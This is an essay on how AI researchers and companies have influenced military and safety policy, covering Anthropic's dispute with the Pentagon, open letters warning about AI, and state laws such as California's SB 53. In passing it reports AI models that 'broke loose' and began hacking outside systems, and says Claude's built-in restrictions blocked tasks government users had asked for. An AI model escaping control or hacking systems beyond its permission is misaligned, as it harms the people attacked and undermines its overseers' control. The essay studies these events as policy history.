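In the spring of 2018, about fifty AI researchers outside South Korea announced a boycott of KAIST, one of the country's leading technical universities. KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that had made cluster munitions. The researchers said they would not work with any part of the university until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance within days, and they ended the boycott.

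The signers did not work for KAIST, but they could withhold visits, joint research and places for its students, all of which a university needs. The boycott would have greatly harmed KAIST and required little sacrifice from each signer. KAIST may not have given up much either, since its president said that it had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. The signers had asked nothing of the South Korean government, and Hanwha was free to develop weapons elsewhere.

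### How Belfield's forecast turned out

Belfield expected the conditions that favoured AI staff to last, but he was unsure whether the supply of specialists would catch up with demand or whether the researchers would stay united.

Employees lost influence over military contracts mainly because they were no longer united. Specialists were still hard to replace, and in 2025 companies were offering a few top researchers packages worth $100 million or more. Belfield had warned that the people who favoured working with armed forces might prove more cohesive than their opponents. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rivalry with China then gave many engineers a reason to support such work.

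Belfield's argument that employees hold a veto over military AI has held up least well. He treats them as a single group, but they are spread across many companies, and the Pentagon needs the consent of staff at only a few. Engineers who were happy to build weapons could join Palantir or Anduril, an arms start-up founded in 2017. Those who objected could work elsewhere, which left nobody at the arms companies to refuse the work. He wrote that the protest had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" the relationship between the military and technology companies, and he was right about the pause.

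### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the refusal came from the management of Anthropic, which did not object to military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a top-secret clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

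In the autumn of 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. An agency may, for example, buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers, and an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. He said both limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

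The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. But it rejected a supplier's right to decide. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack would not have time to wait for the company's answer.

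The two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. If the Pentagon wanted neither of the uses Anthropic ruled out, the limits would hardly have constrained it, and if the law already forbade both, Anthropic would have lost little by dropping them. But laws and contracts leave borderline cases, and the two sides disagreed about who should decide them. The Pentagon could argue that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Anthropic could reply that a manufacturer may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

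Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on emergency production, to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the "supply-chain risk" label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The label is more often applied to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's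 designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

### The letter from rival companies' staff

While Anthropic was still deciding, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was asking their companies for what Anthropic had refused and was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight.

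More than 300 Google employees and about 60 from OpenAI had signed by 27 February. By 2 March there were nearly 900 signatures, about 800 of them from Google. Those 800 were under half of one per cent of Google's workforce, whereas about 3.5 per cent had signed the Maven letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because staff had weeks to collect signatures in 2018 but only days in 2026.

The letter correctly recognized that each company might be willing to refuse if the others did, but that a company refusing alone would lose the contract to a rival without protecting anyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits. On the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order, he announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified network.

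Under OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI kept control of its own safety software and said its security-cleared engineers would stay involved. After criticism from staff and users, Altman admitted the company had rushed, and on 2 March he announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The protection on weapons is weaker because it bars the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, but he had a point about the weapons clause.

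Thirty-eight employees of AI companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. The judge cited the brief when she found that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking out. The government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably did not change the result.

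### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge the labels in different courts. One law was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two labels rested on different statutes.

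| | Ruling of 27 August 2026 | Ruling of 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the judges' view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
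| Notice given to Anthropic | Too late to be lawful | Prompt and fair |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's four-page memorandum, the main justification for the label, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. The day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

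Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary. The company had stated its limits openly, and it had no technical way to change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and later only that the company might tamper with a future version of the model. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they had already told the court contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

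In April, the appeals judges in Washington had refused to suspend the other label while the case went on. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they already traced the label to Anthropic's refusal. The news site MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI in wartime.

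In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. They noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had fixed the problem. The majority also accepted Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

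The different laws explain part of the disagreement, because an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas is more persuasive on the narrow question of military purchasing, because the Pentagon had demanded the contract change before either side went public. Lin is more persuasive on the wider punishment, because a dispute over military contract terms does not explain why the Treasury and the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude within days.

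On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

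Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bind the government to the company's two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and another supplier may accept the terms that Anthropic refused.

### What Congress has done

Only Congress can turn the limits into law for every supplier. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the armed forces would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

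The committee drew mainly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and took parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The Republican majority accepted the text.

These provisions fall well short of what Anthropic had asked for. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon's directive already contains the phrase about human judgment, but putting it into law would stop a defence secretary from dropping the requirement from the new version that Trump has ordered.

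The bills came after the quarrel with Anthropic, which probably drew senators' attention to the subject. But members of both parties had proposed the nuclear rule in 2023, so the dispute cannot explain the whole package. Campaigners, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, were still asking Congress for such rules on 22 October, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

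### How far each government moved

The American government's response to the Maven protest reached only attention, the lowest of the five levels of state response. The Pentagon noticed that it had a problem with engineers and wrote ethical principles to reassure them, but it continued the programme. Maven was "becoming the Pentagon's everything app", according to a September 2026 headline on Defense One. The KAIST boycott reached none of the levels because it changed a university's policy, not a government's.

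The effect of Anthropic's refusal is harder to rate. The executive branch moved the other way, towards requiring every supplier to allow all lawful uses. But days after cutting off Anthropic, it accepted a clause against domestic surveillance in its agreement with OpenAI. That is a commitment of sorts, the third level, although it covers one supplier and largely repeats what the Pentagon said the law already required. In Congress, one committee has taken a position. If the Senate text becomes law, the government will have reached the third level on human judgment over weapons, and Anthropic's refusal will have been one of several causes.

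### When a refusal binds a state

A company's refusal prevents a state from getting work done only if no one else can do it. If each capable supplier independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), a government with one possible supplier would have an 80 per cent chance of going without. The chance that all refuse would fall to about 41 per cent with four suppliers and 17 per cent with eight. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks.

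Companies could improve these odds by refusing together, as the staff asked in their letter. But competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may break antitrust law, and each has a reason to sell anyway. Employees can coordinate across companies more easily, but they have no authority to turn down a contract. Fear of punishment makes joint refusal harder still. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, then estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Any company considering refusal now has to take into account the larger potential loss, which also makes Anthropic's refusal a far costlier signal than Google's was.

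The time it takes to switch suppliers also matters. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to replace Claude. American forces used it to help choose targets in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The government needed the company for a while, but this gave Anthropic little leverage because the Pentagon already had its models and the company could not withdraw them. Unlike striking workers, who stop production at once, an AI company that refuses new terms withholds only its next model. It has more leverage if that model is much better than anyone else's, but only until a rival catches up.

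A government with no other supplier can also try to compel a company to work for it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not use it, and it is unclear whether the act would let him force a company to change a model. An order to a company does not bind its engineers, who could still resign. The scarcity of such engineers would then affect the state directly, which it did not in 2018.

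## Public warnings about advanced AI and the laws that followed

Few AI insiders have refused military work, but well over a thousand have signed public warnings about AI in general. Since 2023, the signers have included the heads of the companies that build it. Some warnings asked governments to stop the development of more powerful systems, but no government has ordered a general pause. Others asked for oversight or protection for staff who speak up, and several governments have acted on some of those requests.

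### What the signers asked for

| Date | Statement | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | More than 1,100 people at launch, over 30,000 by September | Six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers at launch | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority |
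| March 2024 | Beijing statement | Chinese and Western scientists | Red lines, such as no AI copying or improving itself without human approval |
| June 2024 | Right to warn | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | That companies let staff speak about risks |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines | More than 300 prominent people | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
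| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Almost 65,000 people | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | 1,324 employees of AI companies by 2 August | American support for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to pause, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture among the first signers. Musk's signature is weak evidence of alarm, because he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI. The letter's other requests, which the press mostly ignored, included regulators dedicated to AI, government tracking of powerful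 systems and large pools of computing, audits, and public money for safety research.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. Two months later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The signers proposed no measures. The organisers wanted to get people talking and to make it common knowledge that many experts were worried.

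*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism of an employer, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and refrain from retaliation. Its signers also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal acts, while most of what worried them was legal. Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, according to TIME, and six signed anonymously.

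Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped draw up the Beijing red lines. All three later backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as did the Chinese AI company Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Its launch announcement described red lines as "do-not-cross" limits, but the organisers left governments to choose the limits.

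In October 2025, a month after that call, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more. Its statement called for prohibiting superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. One signer explained in Asia Times that the statement, unlike the 2023 letter, asked for a ban. The institute's newsletter named Steve Bannon and Susan Rice among the signers, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

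The largest statement from inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers think that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The statement had 1,134 names at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the software developer Simon Willison found 1,324 five days later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a count showing that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI laboratory. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

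With some exceptions, signers who were closer to building the most powerful systems asked governments to forbid less. Many professors, campaigners and celebrities signed calls for a pause or a ban. Company chiefs signed a one-sentence statement that made no demand, and three years later Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a request for tools for possible future use.

### London, Brussels and Washington in 2023

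The companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected them to stop, because they were locked in a race to the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what had happened instead, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all came after the letter, but they also came after ChatGPT, which by most estimates had reached a hundred million users before the letter was signed.

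The most direct evidence comes from Europe. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two steering the AI Act, published an open reply to the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist statements, agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and called for a world summit. They also promised rules for general-purpose systems, and the Parliament's draft soon included them. EU governments had already put a weaker version into their own draft the previous December, so the letter probably strengthened these rules but did not originate them.

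British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met privately with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. The joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and Downing Street's announcement cited his meeting with the three chief executives. In a speech on 26 October he read out the extinction statement and promised to set up an AI Safety Institute.

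Few warnings influence a head of government so clearly, though Sunak had other motives, since he wanted Britain to be a leading country in AI and a summit cost little. The signers' influence also had limits. In the same speech, Sunak told his audience that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. This was a stated position, the second of the five levels. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each gave less attention to safety. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. A year later in New Delhi, the American delegation promoted AI exports, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,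 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced "the rejection of global governance".

The British institute has done better. It tests new models, often before release, and has kept doing so since Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. That puts it at the fifth level, though companies submit their models voluntarily and the institute cannot block a release. The new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, which the Biden administration announced during the Bletchley summit, also continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

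President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than anything in London. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share their safety test results, and to require owners of very large computing clusters to report them. These rules were close to the tracking of powerful systems and pools of computing that the pause letter had called for.

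Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, gave a different account of why Biden acted. He told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given the president more to worry about. Biden had also questioned technology executives, scientists and civil rights groups in months of meetings. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI "bill of rights" in 2022, before any of the letters, and policy researchers had been writing about tracking computing power for years. The insiders probably influenced the part of the order on the largest models, but they had little to do with the longer parts on discrimination, workers and privacy.

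The order reached the third level, commitment, and companies had begun to report under it. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### How California vetoed one bill and passed another

California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is the best place to look for the effect of a warning on a law. Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, has said he became interested in the issue through conversations with people in AI there. He published an outline of a bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors.

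The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them and protected staff who reported dangers.

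OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. On 9 September 2024, after the legislature passed the bill, more than a hundred current and former employees of these companies and xAI urged him to sign it. They wrote that it was feasible for companies to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm. Many signers were therefore contradicting their own managers, which made the letter more credible than most.

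Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect, especially on developers who share their models openly. In his veto message he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention the employees. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had criticized it.

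On the same day, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI company and written against SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended requiring companies to disclose more about safety, protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting incidents. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and in July he rewrote it to follow the group's report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and his office credited the report.

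SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Several parts of SB 53 have traceable origins. Companies invented the frameworks, starting with Anthropic in September 2023, and Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would make existing practice compulsory. The whistleblower section addresses the complaint in the right-to-warn letter by protecting staff who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law, and by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It is narrower than the letter's signers wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the authorities or within the company,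 but they have no new right to go to the press. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former staff, and eight of the thirteen signers had already left their companies.

Among the other parts, the duty to report incidents came through the academics, and groups more interested in economic fairness than in extinction supported the plan for a public computing centre. None of this would have mattered if Congress had barred states from regulating AI, as Republican leaders tried to do in the summer of 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill after governors of both parties objected.

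A similar law might well have passed without the employees' letter of September 2024, since Wiener had shown that he would keep trying. Without any insiders, the law would have looked very different, because there would have been no company frameworks to copy and no former staff to explain why ordinary whistleblower law did not cover them. SB 53 is at the third level and will reach the fourth if the state enforces it against an unwilling company.

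### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course within a single year. Its co-author, the legislator Alex Bores, was himself an industry insider who had been an engineer at Palantir and left over the company's work for the immigration authorities. The version that passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December only after the legislature agreed to replace most of the text, including that prohibition, with provisions modelled on California's.

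The remaining provisions are stricter than SB 53 in one respect. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration for these developers.

Illinois added a check on whether companies follow what they publish. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Insiders helped indirectly, through staff complaints that preceded OpenAI's endorsement. Both states have reached the third level. Their laws may not last, since the White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws. In July, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database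 of AI legislation, listed the proposal as not yet enacted.

### Washington in 2026

The federal government started to look at new models for its own reasons. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). About ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July, according to the legal site Lawfare. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. It counts as changed practice, the fourth level, because a government had stopped people from using an AI system over what it might do, but Anthropic had not asked for it. Trump later said that his administration had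 stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared at the end of July and cannot have caused any of this. Its signers asked the government to build on existing work on monitoring releases. Other events were also competing for officials' attention. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) noted that the statement followed incidents in which models "broke loose", and by then Congress had many questions for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) stressed that many of the signers were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

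The warnings grew sharper in September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). This was the first time the heads of rival companies had jointly asked to be held back.

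Trump responded the next day from a golf tournament in Ireland. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" and said that whoever wins AI wins. In The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026), he called himself the only guardrail that AI needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, saying he wanted some safety measures and proposing to gather the industry's leaders for "one big meeting".

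At a White House meeting on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to supervise themselves by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page with "four layers of controls and auditing" and a vague reference to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working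 with companies instead of regulating them.

The executives' call probably explains the accord's timing, since Johnson suggested the meeting one day after Amodei spoke. The incidents probably had more influence than the call on its content. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings before its models began hacking outside systems.

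The accord puts the American government at the second level, a stated position, because only the companies made promises in it. The position has since become more precise. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January. If the government made those standards compulsory, it would reach the third level.

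Officials have been less keen to disclose information about their own work. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of groups asked the White House to release the framework it uses to review new models, so that Congress could draw on it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to the technology news site The Information.

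### Trump, Xi and "guardrails"

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to take up the idea at their September talks. Axios reported that after those talks the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

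The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Part of it was not new, since Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Jointly, the two governments have given the issue attention, or at most stated a vague position. No official has credited the scientists or the employees. Bessent's point about human control is similar to what Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in 2024, but any government would say the same, so the wording and the timing show only that some influence was possible.

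The September 2025 call for red lines set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for an international agreement, and there is no sign of one yet. The United Nations now holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, a month before the call, so the call cannot have led to it.

### Why disclosure laws pass and stops do not

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, although both bills came from the same senator, affected the same companies and used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. He said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to the largest models, but SB 53 has the same limit, so that reason cannot fully explain his decisions. The important difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, whereas a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a mediocre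 framework and following it. Hochul removed a similar prohibition on releasing dangerous models from the New York bill.

Disclosure laws also required little new from the companies most able to fight them. Sixteen of those companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring publication mainly affected those that had not kept their promise. A pause would cost every leading company a great deal of money, and its investors more.

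Rivalry between countries matters most for the larger requests, because a government that makes its companies pause AI development may lose a great deal if other countries do not, while one that only requires them to publish safety plans loses almost nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause by both the United States and China is worth 10 to each of them, a race is worth 4, and pausing while the other side races is worth nothing. If racing while the other pauses is worth only 6, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger the winner too, a government should pause once it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it is worth 12, the government should race however likely the other is to pause.

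*Pacing the Frontier* addresses the first situation. Its signers say that no company or country will slow down alone and that nobody has the tools to do it together. Better verification would make each government more confident that its rival had really paused. Trump's reply belongs to the second situation. He thinks winning is worth more than a joint pause, so better verification would not change his mind. The insiders would have to persuade him that the winner could still lose control of what it had built, and he has dismissed that possibility.

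The 2023 letter also had a practical weakness. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify but did not explain how, and its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", is hard to measure before a model exists. The state laws avoid the measurement problem by using figures a company already has, its revenue and the amount of computing it used.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Congress is divided and that Trump's allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. She thinks major legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. The government has refused a rule that would hold back the whole American industry, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June suggests that it does not lack the legal power. It found the authority within days when it wanted one company's models off the market.

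A disclosure law may still make a later stop easier, because regulators who have read three years of incident reports will know far more about what to forbid than the drafters of SB 1047 did. The law may also make a stop less likely, if officials can point to the published frameworks whenever someone asks for more. Illinois will be an early test. If an auditor finds in 2028 that a company has ignored its own framework, the legislature will have to decide how to respond.

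### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. Within days, the four objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds. They wanted lawmakers to deal with exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and academics made a related complaint about the Bletchley summit, saying that people already affected by AI had almost no seats there. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a similar argument in London as the summit opened, asking whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

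Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already argued in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use, and that it was not too early to set up institutions. The experiments on newspaper readers broadly support him, as far as public opinion goes.

Legislation is a better test of whether the argument over catastrophe displaces action on present harms, since a legislature has limited time. The argument did not stop such action in California or in Washington. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including laws on deepfakes and on labelling AI-made content. Biden's order covered discrimination in housing and hiring as well as the largest models.

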